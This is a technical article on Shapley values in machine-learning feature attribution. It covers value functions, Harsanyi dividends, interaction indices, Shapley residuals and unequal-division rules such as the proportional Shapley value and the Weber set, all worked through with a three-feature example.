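# Shapley values and coefficients assigned to subsets of features

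## Value functions, Shapley values and coefficients on subsets

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction for one input among the features of that input. The features might be the entries on a loan application, the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. For a rejected loan applicant, an attribution shows how much of the score came from income, how much from age, and so on. Many attribution methods give each feature a single number. One leading approach calculates that number with the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Other methods also give numbers to sets of features, so income and age have a joint coefficient as well as separate ones.

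### From a prediction to a game

Let N be the set of d features and f(x) the model's output for the input x. A value function, or game, v assigns a number to every subset S of N. In attribution, v(S) is usually the model's output when only the features in S are known, so v(N) is the prediction f(x) and v(∅) is the output when nothing about the input is known. The term "game" comes from cooperative game theory, where the elements of N are players and v(S) is what the players in S can earn together. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to explain predictions with Shapley values, in 2010. The best-known form of this approach is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

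Most models cannot run on half an input, so something has to stand in for the missing features. Write R for the features that are not in S. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews the three most popular stand-ins, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, build their framework on the same three:

- A fixed baseline. The missing features take their values from one reference input b, for example all zeros: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R).
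- The marginal distribution. The missing features take values that occur in the data, whatever the known features are, and v(S) is the average output: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
- The conditional distribution. The missing features vary only as they do among inputs that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The three forms of v can differ even with two features. Suppose a model multiplies two yes-or-no features, both equal to 1 in the input being explained, and suppose that in the data the two features always agree and equal 1 half of the time. When only the first feature is known, v is 0 with a baseline of zeros, 1/2 with the marginal distribution and 1 with the conditional one. The marginal and conditional forms are equal when the features are independent. The conditional form also needs a distribution that is usually unknown, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular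 Foundation Models* (2026) addresses how to estimate it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most important modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Once it is chosen, Shapley values and subset coefficients depend on the model only through the 2^d numbers v(S).

### The Shapley value

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained the value using a random queue. The players join the group one at a time, in an order chosen uniformly at random. A player's marginal contribution is the change in v when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average of this change over all orderings. If the players are features, the known part of the input grows from nothing to the whole, and each feature is assigned the change in output when it is added, averaged over all d! orderings.

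Many orderings put the same set S ahead of feature i, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The weight is a count of orderings. The members of S can precede i in |S|! ways, the remaining features can follow in (d − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are d! orderings in all.

A game with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Its numbers belong to no particular model:

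| S | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

In the ordering 2, 3, 1, feature 2 arrives first and adds 2. Feature 3 then raises v from 2 to 4 and adds 2, and feature 1 raises it from 4 to 12 and adds 8. All six orderings together give:

| Ordering | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
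| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The Shapley values are therefore φ_1 = 5, φ_2 = 4 and φ_3 = 3. The subset formula gives the same values. For feature 1, it gives (1/3)·4 + (1/6)·2 + (1/6)·4 + (1/3)·8 = 5. Whichever feature comes last adds 8, because any two features together are worth 4. The Shapley values differ because of what the features add in first or second place. Feature 3 adds nothing when it comes first but still has a value of 3.

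### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orderings is one way to divide 12 among three features, and there are endless others. The usual argument for this one is axiomatic. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the conditions in plain words, and for features they read as follows:

- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the example, 5 + 4 + 3 = 12.
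- Symmetry: two features that contribute the same amount to every set of other features get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that contributes nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its values by that constant.

In his 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, Shapley proved that only one rule meets these conditions, and it is the average over orderings. (His own list had three axioms, since one of them covered both efficiency and dummy, and it asked only for additivity, the part of linearity about sums.)

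The proof uses unanimity games. The unanimity game of a set T equals 1 when all members of T are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T contribute nothing, so their Shapley values are zero by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so their values are equal by symmetry, and those values add up to 1 by efficiency. Each member of T therefore gets 1/|T|. Every game with v(∅) = 0 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games (the weights are the game's dividends), so linearity determines its Shapley values too. A nonzero v(∅) doesn't change the result, because Shapley values depend only on differences of v.

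How much the theorem justifies depends on how convincing one finds its axioms, and some are more convincing than others. Serrano identifies additivity as the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value is also the only value that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality, so additivity need not be assumed. Marginality requires that a player get the same amount in two games whenever the player's marginal contributions are the same in both, which is much easier to defend as a principle. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result for SHAP builds on Young's version.

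A more serious limit is that the theorem fixes the φ_i only for a given game v, and a model does not come with one. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several methods whose outputs are all called Shapley values but which differ in how they switch features off. Each method's output is unique for its own v, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

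### Eight values from three numbers

Even with v settled, the Shapley values hold much less than the game does. One can try to rebuild the example from them by adding up the values of the features in each set:

| S | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 12 |

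The two rows agree only at the ends, where efficiency forces them to. No other choice of three numbers would reproduce v either. To match the single features, they would have to be 4, 2 and 0, which would give 6 for {1,2} instead of 4. A sum of one number per feature can reproduce v only if each feature adds the same amount to every subset it joins. A game on d features with v(∅) = 0 has 2^d − 1 free numbers but only d Shapley values. For three features that is 7 against 3, and for twenty it is 1,048,575 against 20.

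Several rules that each assign one number per feature might together recover the information that a single rule loses. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, studies this for semivalues, which are averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on how many features are already present. The Shapley value is one of them. All semivalues together determine the game when there are three features, but not when there are four or more. For d features they provide d² − d + 1 independent numbers, which for ten features is 91 of the 1,023 needed. One of Fried's examples has four features, which can be labelled so that v is 1 for {1,2} and {3,4}, −1 for {1,3} and {2,4}, and 0 for every other set. Every semivalue gives all four features zero, so a reader of those attributions would conclude that the features have no effect, even though the output rises or falls depending on which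 pair is present.

The loss in Fried's constructed game also appears in ordinary models. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared the effect of each feature alone with its effect when all the others are present, and sorted features by whether the others left that effect unchanged, amplified it, made it redundant, switched it off or reversed it. Across eight real tabular datasets, 45 to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values fell into different categories. The share depends on the thresholds that separate the categories, so it is better read as "about half". Similarly, in the three-feature example, each feature adds 8 when the other two are present, but alone they add 4, 2 and 0.

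### Discrete derivatives and the meaning of "interaction"

If coefficients on single features cannot represent the whole game, a method can add coefficients for pairs such as {1,2} and {1,3}, and for larger subsets up to the full set if necessary. Each added coefficient should measure the joint effect of its features beyond their separate effects, and the standard tool for this is the discrete derivative.

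For one feature it is just the marginal contribution in a context T, a set of other features already present:

Δ_i v(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

For two features i and j, with T containing neither, it is

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The second expression is the marginal contribution of i when j is present minus the marginal contribution of i when j is absent, and it is symmetric in i and j. If it is positive, each feature increases the other's marginal contribution, and if it is negative, each reduces it, as happens when two features carry the same information. Derivatives for larger sets follow the same pattern. For three features, the derivative is the change in the derivative of any two of them when the third is added.

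Different mechanisms can produce discrete derivatives with the same sign. Oh gives the examples of an OR of two inputs that are both on, and an AND of two inputs of which one is off. In the OR the two inputs are substitutes, while in the AND the off input blocks the other. If each input is independently on half of the time, the marginal value function gives a discrete derivative of −1/4 in both cases.

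With three or more features there is a further complication, which is that the derivative of a pair depends on the context. In the example, features 1 and 2 with nothing else present give

Δ_12 v(∅) = 4 − 4 − 2 + 0 = −2,

and with feature 3 already present they give

Δ_12 v({3}) = 12 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 4.

So the two features together contribute less than the sum of their separate contributions when feature 3 is absent, and more when it is present. In the unanimity game of {1,2}, the derivative of the pair is 1 with or without feature 3. In the unanimity game of {1,2,3}, it is 0 without feature 3 and 1 with it. The difference between −2 and 4 therefore comes entirely from the part of the game that needs all three features, and any method that reports a coefficient for the pair must specify how much of that part to assign to the pair.

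Methods decide this differently and give incompatible answers. An interaction index is a rule that turns a value function into coefficients on subsets. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, describe a large class of these indices as weighted averages of the discrete derivative over contexts. For features 1 and 2, putting all the weight on the empty context gives −2, and putting it all on the fullest context, which contains feature 3, gives 4. The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally and gives 1, while the chaining interaction index puts two thirds of the weight on the context with feature 3 and gives 2. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency determine a unique answer for single features. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Faith-Shap* that when these axioms are extended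 to sets of features, many indices satisfy them as soon as pairs get coefficients, so each proposal has to add a condition of its own. The size of the interaction between features 1 and 2 therefore depends on the index, as does its sign in this game.

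## Harsanyi dividends and their equal division

The simplest interaction index uses only the empty context. It assigns each set S the dividend m(S), the part of v(S) that the smaller subsets of S do not account for. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by the economist John Harsanyi, in which every coalition of players has a dividend, positive or negative, to distribute among its members. Harsanyi showed that if each coalition divides its dividend equally, every player receives their Shapley value. Dividing each subset's coefficient equally among its features and adding up each feature's shares therefore gives one number per feature.

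### From values to dividends and back

The recursive definition works upwards from the smallest sets. The empty set has m(∅) = v(∅), and for every other set

m(S) = v(S) − Σ m(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S except S itself. With v(∅) = 0, a single feature's dividend is its value alone, m(i) = v(i), and a pair's dividend is m(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j). Substituting the smaller dividends into the larger ones gives a formula in terms of v alone:

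m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where T now runs over all subsets of S, including S. This alternating sum is the discrete derivative of S with no other features present.

In the three-feature example, m(12) is −2, the derivative found earlier for features 1 and 2 with nothing else present. The full set has value 12 and the dividends of its smaller subsets add up to 6, so the dividend of the triple is 6. The alternating sum gives the same result, 12 − 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 6.

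| S | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| m(S) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Rearranging the recursive definition gives the inverse formula, in which v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S. For {2,3} that is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The dividends are the only coefficients with this property, because the equation for the empty set fixes m(∅), the equation for {i} then fixes m(i), and each larger set likewise adds one equation and one unknown. The alternating sum solves these equations. Summing it over all subsets of S leaves only v(S), because v(L) for any proper subset L of S appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign and cancels. The 2^d dividends therefore determine the 2^d values, and vice versa.

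The dividends are also the coefficients of a polynomial. Let z_i be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The example is then

v = 4z_1 + 2z_2 − 2z_1z_2 + 2z_2z_3 + 6z_1z_2z_3.

For some models, this polynomial closely resembles the model's own formula. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) uses the example β_0 + β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + β_3x_1² + β_4x_2² + β_5x_1x_2. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the dividend of feature 1 is β_1x_1 + β_3x_1², the sum of the terms that involve only x_1, and the dividend of the pair is β_5x_1x_2. A dividend therefore belongs to a set of features and can be any function of them. With another value function, part of the product term can be included in the dividends of the single features.

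The dividends also give the discrete derivative of S in any other context T, which is the sum of m(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of T. For features 1 and 2 with feature 3 present, this is m(12) + m(123) = 4, as before. Fumagalli and colleagues contrast the dividend with the Co-Möbius transform, which takes the derivative of S with all the other features present. The dividend describes how features combine when nothing else about the input is known. Models rarely operate in that condition, so a large dividend on a small set may not matter much for the complete input.

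### Why equal division gives the Shapley value

Each product in the polynomial is a unanimity game, since it equals 1 only when all of its features are present. As in the uniqueness proof, each member of S gets 1/|S| from the unanimity game of S, and linearity then gives the Shapley value of the whole game:

φ_i = Σ m(S) / |S|,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i. The constant m(∅) belongs to no feature and drops out. According to Dehez, Shapley himself derived the formula with marginal contributions from this one, six years before Harsanyi gave the weights their interpretation as dividends.

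In the example, each row below divides one dividend equally among the members of its set.

| Set | Dividend | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 4 | | |
| {2} | 2 | | 2 | |
| {3} | 0 | | | 0 |
| {1,2} | −2 | −1 | −1 | |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| {2,3} | 2 | | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The random queue gives the same result without the axioms. When features arrive one at a time, a set's dividend is added to the total when its last member arrives, and counts toward that member's marginal contribution. In the ordering 2, 3, 1, feature 2 contributes m(2) = 2, feature 3 contributes m(3) + m(23) = 2, and feature 1 contributes m(1) + m(12) + m(13) + m(123) = 8. Each member of S is the last of S to arrive in an equal share of all orderings, so m(S) counts toward each member's contribution in a fraction 1/|S| of them.

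In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) use the polynomial form to avoid going through all 2^d subsets. They approximate the model near an input with a compactly stored function that is linear in each (possibly transformed) feature, then compute the approximation's Shapley values exactly. If the approximation is within ε of the model's value for every subset, each of its Shapley values is within 2ε of the model's.

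Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld compare the weight 1/|S| with two others from causal mediation analysis, which studies how an effect passes through intermediate variables. The pure indirect effect of a feature is its own dividend alone, which gives 4, 2 and 0 in the example. The total indirect effect is the sum of the dividends of all sets containing the feature, which gives 8, 8 and 8. The Shapley values, 5, 4 and 3, are sums of the same dividends, each weighted by 1/|S|. Only the Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), because their weights on each dividend sum to 1 across the features.

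Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld regard equal division as a reason, independent of the axioms, to think the Shapley value is fair. This argument is only as strong as the justification for equal shares. The members of a set are interchangeable in its unanimity game, but they may play very different roles in the model, and other rules divide the same dividends unequally.

### When a single dividend equals a Shapley value

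The feature's own dividend enters its Shapley value in full, so the two differ by the shares it receives from larger sets. The exact condition for m(i) = φ_i is therefore

Σ m(S) / |S| = 0, over all sets S that contain i and at least one other feature.

In the example, these shares are 1 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 and 3 for feature 3, so none of the three satisfies it.

Every feature of an additive game satisfies the condition, because the dividends of sets with two or more features are zero. A model that is a sum of one-feature functions produces an additive game when missing features take their values from the marginal distribution. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values then recover the individual functions, even if the features are strongly dependent.

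This can fail with the conditional distribution. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, consider the linear model x_1 + 3x_2 at the input (1, 1), where both features are standard normal variables with correlation α. If α is not zero, knowing one feature gives information about the other. The dividends are 1 + 3α and 3 + α for the single features and −4α for the pair. Dividing the pair's dividend equally gives Shapley values of 1 + α and 3 − α. The model contains no interaction, so the pair's dividend comes entirely from the correlation in the data.

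The condition can also hold without additivity. Take three features and let every pair have a dividend of −1 and the triple a dividend of 3. Each feature belongs to two pairs and the triple, so its shares are −1/2, −1/2 and 1, which add up to zero. If the single features have dividends 4, 2 and 0, the Shapley values are also 4, 2 and 0:

| S | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
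| Additive game | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Pairs at −1, triple at 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Feature 3 has a Shapley value of zero in both games. In the additive game, adding it never changes the game's value. In the other game, adding it to feature 1 or feature 2 alone lowers the game's value by 1, and adding it to both raises the value by 1.

Such cancellation needs at least three features, since with two the only share is half of m(12) and nothing can offset it. With three features, all of them satisfy the condition at once only if the dividends follow this pattern, up to a common multiple. For d features, the condition sets d equations for 2^d − d − 1 higher-order dividends, so the number that can be chosen freely grows quickly with d. With ten features, 1,003 of the 1,013 higher-order dividends can be chosen freely and the remaining ten adjusted to make all the shares cancel.

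### What equal division loses

The dividends cannot be recovered from the Shapley values, because many sets of dividends give the same values. Suppose two features are worth 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has a dividend of 0, and the pair has a dividend of 1. If they are instead worth 1 whenever at least one is present, each feature has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases.

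*Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985) describes this loss in general terms. Two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference is a game in which every feature's Shapley value is zero. Such games form a space of dimension 2^d − d − 1, which is 4 for three features. *Games with Identical Shapley Values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues, 2018) surveys simple games from which one can build the whole space. One family takes a set O of two or more features and assigns the value 1 when exactly one member of O is present, and 0 otherwise. The members of O are interchangeable and the full set of features has value 0, so every feature's Shapley value is zero.

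These games can replace the unanimity games of the larger sets. Any game is then still a unique weighted sum of the new games and the unanimity games of single features, and the weights on the single features are its Shapley values. In the three-feature example, the weights are 5, 4 and 3 for the single features, −1, −2 and −3 for the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and 2 for the triple. The weights on the larger sets are harder to interpret. For example, the pair {1,3} has a weight of −2, although features 1 and 3 together are worth exactly the sum of what they are worth alone.

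Kumar and colleagues show how this loss can affect someone reading an explanation. They compare the models x_1 + x_2 + x_3 and x_1 + 2x_2x_3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. In the first model, each feature has a dividend of 1. In the second, m(1) = 1, m(23) = 2 and the rest are zero. Both models give Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1, but in the second a small increase in x_2 changes the output twice as much as an equal increase in x_1.

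Their other example is a rule that admits applicants whose score, g + d − 2gd, is positive. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department would score 2 and be admitted. If both variables average zero and are independent, the rejected applicant's dividends are 1 for g, 1 for d and −2 for the pair, and both Shapley values are zero. An auditor who saw only the Shapley values would find no sign that gender had decided the outcome.

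### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose publishing each Shapley value with a measure of how much it leaves out. Their measure builds on a construction in Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*. Stern and Tettenhorst place the 2^d subsets of features at the corners of a hypercube, with an edge between any two subsets that differ by one feature, and label each edge with the change in v when that feature joins. For feature i, they keep the numbers on the edges where i joins and set all the others to zero. They then find a game v_i whose own changes along the edges are the best least-squares fit to these numbers. They prove that the games v_i add up to v and that v_i(N) is the Shapley value of feature i.

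The fit is exact only if feature i makes the same marginal contribution in every context. Otherwise mismatches remain on the edges, and the vector of these mismatches is the feature's Shapley residual. It is zero exactly when every set containing i and at least one other feature has a zero dividend, which is a stricter condition than the shares of those dividends cancelling. All the residuals are zero exactly when the game is additive. In the game where each pair has a dividend of −1 and the triple has a dividend of 3, each residual has length about 1.3, even though the Shapley values equal the dividends of the single features.

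With two features, each residual has a length of half the absolute value of m(12). In the main three-feature example the lengths are √11, √19 and √23, or about 3.3, 4.4 and 4.8. Dividing each by the length of the vector of that feature's four marginal contributions gives 0.33, 0.48 and 0.58. The Shapley value is least adequate for feature 3, which has a Shapley value of 3 but contributes 0, 0, 2 and 8 in the four contexts.

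Kumar and colleagues tested the measure on a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. Among 1,000 test cases, they found a group in which light had a Shapley value near zero but a large residual. In one such case, with a light level of 320 and an hour of 10, the average prediction was 0.24. Knowing only the light raised it to 0.40, knowing only the hour left it at 0.25, and knowing both lowered it to 0.01. Light therefore contributes +0.16 on its own and −0.24 once the hour is known, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.04. The dividend of the pair is −0.40, and light's residual has a length of 0.20, five times the size of its Shapley value.

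This is good evidence that the cancellation occurs in a fitted model, though a tree with two features is a very small test. The computation required is a serious obstacle for larger models, because Kumar and colleagues compute the complete game, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. They also leave open whether people make better decisions when they see the residuals. Anyone who has the complete game can also compute all the dividends, which identify the interacting sets directly, but the residual has the advantage of being a single number per feature that can be printed beside the Shapley value.

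### Reading the sign of a dividend

Features can have a negative dividend without working against each other. In the pair where either feature suffices, each feature alone raises the value from 0 to 1, and adding the second leaves it at 1. The dividends of the single features count the same gain twice, and the pair's dividend of −1 corrects for this.

Larger sets can have negative dividends for the same reason. In the glove game, which Stern and Tettenhorst use as an example, player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 each own a right glove, and only a complete pair has value, which is 1. The sets {1,2} and {1,3} each have a dividend of 1. All three players together still have only one complete pair, so the set {1,2,3} has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Equal division gives player 1 a Shapley value of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and players 2 and 3 a value of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

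The sign of a pair's dividend also depends on which output is explained. Suppose that either of two facts is enough for a bank to reject a loan. For the probability of rejection, each fact has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1. For the probability of approval, the signs are reversed, because the two probabilities add up to one. The facts are equally redundant in both cases, so the sign of the pair's dividend means little unless it is compared with the signs of the single dividends.

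The dividend also depends on the reference values. For a term c·x_i·x_j with independent features and the marginal value function, the dividend of the pair is c times the product of the two features' deviations from their means. Oh points out that a term with a negative coefficient can therefore give a positive interaction, for instance when one feature is above its mean and the other is below. A negative dividend for one input is not evidence that the model has learned a negative relationship.

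When a feature's single dividend is positive and its dividend with another feature is negative, the two features may substitute for each other, or the other feature may switch the first one's effect off (gating). The pair's dividend is −1/4 in both Oh's OR case and Oh's AND case, but the single dividends are 1/4 and 1/4 in the OR case, and 1/4 and −1/4 in the AND case, where the second input is off. The mechanisms can therefore be distinguished using all three dividends, but not using the pair's dividend alone.

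Oh's taxonomy of August 2026 turns this comparison into a rule that works without knowing which feature is the partner. It uses three quantities for each feature:

- the standalone effect, v(i) − v(∅), which is the feature's own dividend;
- the effect in context, v(N) − v(N without i), which is the sum of all dividends of sets containing the feature;
- the effect of the remaining features, v(N without i) − v(∅).

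If a feature's effect in context is weaker than its standalone effect, the rule labels it "redundant" when the remaining features reproduce at least half of what was lost, and "gated" otherwise. In the OR case, the first input's effect falls from 1/4 alone to 0 in context, and the other input supplies 1/4 by itself, so the label is "redundant". In the AND case, the first input loses the same amount, but the other input contributes −1/4, so the label is "gated". The other labels are the categories described earlier, plus "inactive" for a feature with little effect both alone and in context.

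Oh tested the rule on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to functions with a known mechanism. Classifying features by only their own coefficient and the pair's interaction value never separated redundant from gated features. The taxonomy, which adds a comparison with the remaining features, correctly identified 74% of the redundant features and 76% of the gated ones. Applying the same rule to Shapley interaction values, with the summed attribution of the other features as the third quantity, worked about as well. The improvement comes from the added comparison, so a user who already has interaction values needs no new attribution method.

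In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect on its own, averaging $7,776 in absolute size, but its interaction with the rest of the input changed sign with body-mass index. This interaction added $7,198 on average to the effect of smoking for smokers with an index of 30 or more, and subtracted $8,804 on average for smokers below 30. The $7,198 average comes from only seven people, and both averages describe the fitted model rather than the causes of medical costs.

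The labels likewise describe what the model uses, which can differ from what the data contain. When Oh gave the models two nearly identical features, they relied mainly on one of them, and the boosted trees' second copy was labeled "inactive" instead of "redundant" in 72% of cases. Two features that carry the same information may have no negative dividend between them if the model ignores one.

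## Dividing an interaction unequally

Equal division gives every feature in a set the same share of the set's dividend, even when the features play different roles in the model. Several proposals divide the dividend unequally.

### The Harsanyi set and the Weber set

Let λ_i(S) be the share of m(S) that goes to feature i. For each set S, the shares of its members are non-negative and add up to one. The attribution of feature i is then

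φ_i = Σ λ_i(S) m(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i. The Harsanyi set consists of all attributions that some choice of shares can produce. Dehez credits it to two independent sources, Vasil'ev's Russian papers of 1975 and 1978 and a 1977 paper by Hammer, Peled and Sorensen, who named it the selectope. Every attribution in it satisfies efficiency, because the shares use up each dividend completely. The Shapley value is the case λ_i(S) = 1/|S|.

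In the three-feature example, feature 1 receives its own dividend of 4, between −2 and 0 from {1,2}, and between 0 and 6 from the triple. Its attribution in the set can therefore be anything from 2 to 10.

The Weber set starts from the random queue instead. Each feature still gets its average marginal contribution, but some orderings may be more probable than others. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value. (With four or more features, some unequal probabilities do too, such as equal weight on all even permutations and none on the odd ones.) Frye and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the probabilities reflect which features cause which others. If feature 1 causes the other two, one might allow only the orderings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. Weighting both equally gives attributions of 4, 4 and 4 in the example.

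In any ordering, each dividend goes to the member of its set that arrives last. Averaging over orderings therefore also shares out the dividends, with λ_i(S) equal to the probability that i arrives last among the members of S. So the Weber set lies inside the Harsanyi set, as Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev note in *On Harsanyi Payoff Vectors and the Weber Set*. The Harsanyi set can also contain attributions outside the Weber set. In the example, giving the triple's 6 to feature 1, the −2 of {1,2} to feature 2 and the 2 of {2,3} to feature 3 produces attributions of 10, 0 and 2. No mixture of orderings produces these numbers, because whenever feature 1 arrives last and takes the 6, it has also arrived after feature 2 and must take the −2. According to Dehez, the two sets coincide when no dividend of order two or more is negative.

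### Shares in proportion to stand-alone values

A simple way to choose unequal shares is to give each feature a weight and divide each dividend in proportion to its members' weights. Shapley proposed such weighted values in 1953. When some dividends are negative, raising a feature's weight can lower its attribution. In the example, with weights of 0, 1 and 10, feature 1 gets 4. Raising its weight to 1 lowers its attribution to 3.5, because it now takes half of the −2 and only a twelfth of the 6. Dehez credits Owen with noticing this problem in 1968 and calls it embarrassing if the weights are interpreted as importance.

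The weights in these rules come from outside the game. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, take them from the game itself and use each player's value alone:

λ_i(S) = v(i) / Σ v(j), where the sum runs over the members j of S.

In the example the weights are 4, 2 and 0.

| Set | Dividend | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
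| {1} | 4 | 4 | | |
| {2} | 2 | | 2 | |
| {3} | 0 | | | 0 |
| {1,2} | −2 | −1.33 | −0.67 | |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| {2,3} | 2 | | 2 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 5, 4 and 3. A single feature with zero weight always arrives first in the queue and gets only v(i). Giving feature 3 zero weight therefore reduces its share from 3 to 0, because it is worth nothing alone, even though it adds 8 when the other two features are present. Feature 1 then arrives last with probability 2/3, so it gets (2/3)·8 + (1/3)·4 ≈ 6.67.

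Béal and colleagues define the rule only for games in which all the v(i) are nonzero and have the same sign. A single zero causes no problem, as the example shows, but if two features both have v(i) = 0, their shares of the interaction between them are 0/0. This is a serious gap for feature attribution, because two features that have an effect only in combination are each worth nothing alone, and the rule cannot divide their interaction.

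Mixed signs are easier to handle. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, use the absolute values |v(i)| as weights. Their method explains the uncertainty of a prediction rather than the prediction itself, so their value function is the width or an endpoint of the model's prediction interval. On data about comments on Facebook posts, the feature ranking depended on whether they used equal or proportional shares. They suggest computing both and trusting the rankings more when they agree.

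The proportional value keeps efficiency, the dummy axiom and the equal treatment of interchangeable features, but gives up linearity. Suppose that two features are worth 1 each alone and their pair dividend is 1. The rule splits this dividend in half. Now add a game with no interaction, in which feature 1 is worth 3 and feature 2 is worth 1. The stand-alone values become 4 and 2, so the rule splits the same dividend 2/3 to 1/3. When a model is the sum of two others, its attributions therefore need not equal the sum of theirs.

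In return, the proportional rule has a property that the Shapley value lacks. Besner (2017), in *Axiomatizations of the proportional Shapley value*, calls it player splitting: if one player splits into two who together have the same effect, the other players' values do not change. Suppose two features are worth 2 each alone and have a pair dividend of 6, so both rules give each feature 5. Now store feature 2 as two columns, each worth 1 alone, and let the interaction with feature 1 require both columns. The Shapley value of feature 1 falls to 2 + 6/3 = 4, while its proportional value stays at 5. This property is appealing because the same information can be stored in different numbers of columns, as when a date is stored as either one column or three.

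### Are the Shapley axioms the right ones for features?

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the axioms do little to justify an attribution, because they do not help with the choice of v. The one axiom that Il Idrissi and colleagues consider essential is efficiency, because it ties the attributions to the quantity that the user wants to explain. They recommend three steps:

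1. Choose a quantity worth explaining, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's output.
2. Choose a value function for which v(N) equals that quantity.
3. Choose an efficient rule, from the Weber or Harsanyi set, that makes the result easy to interpret.

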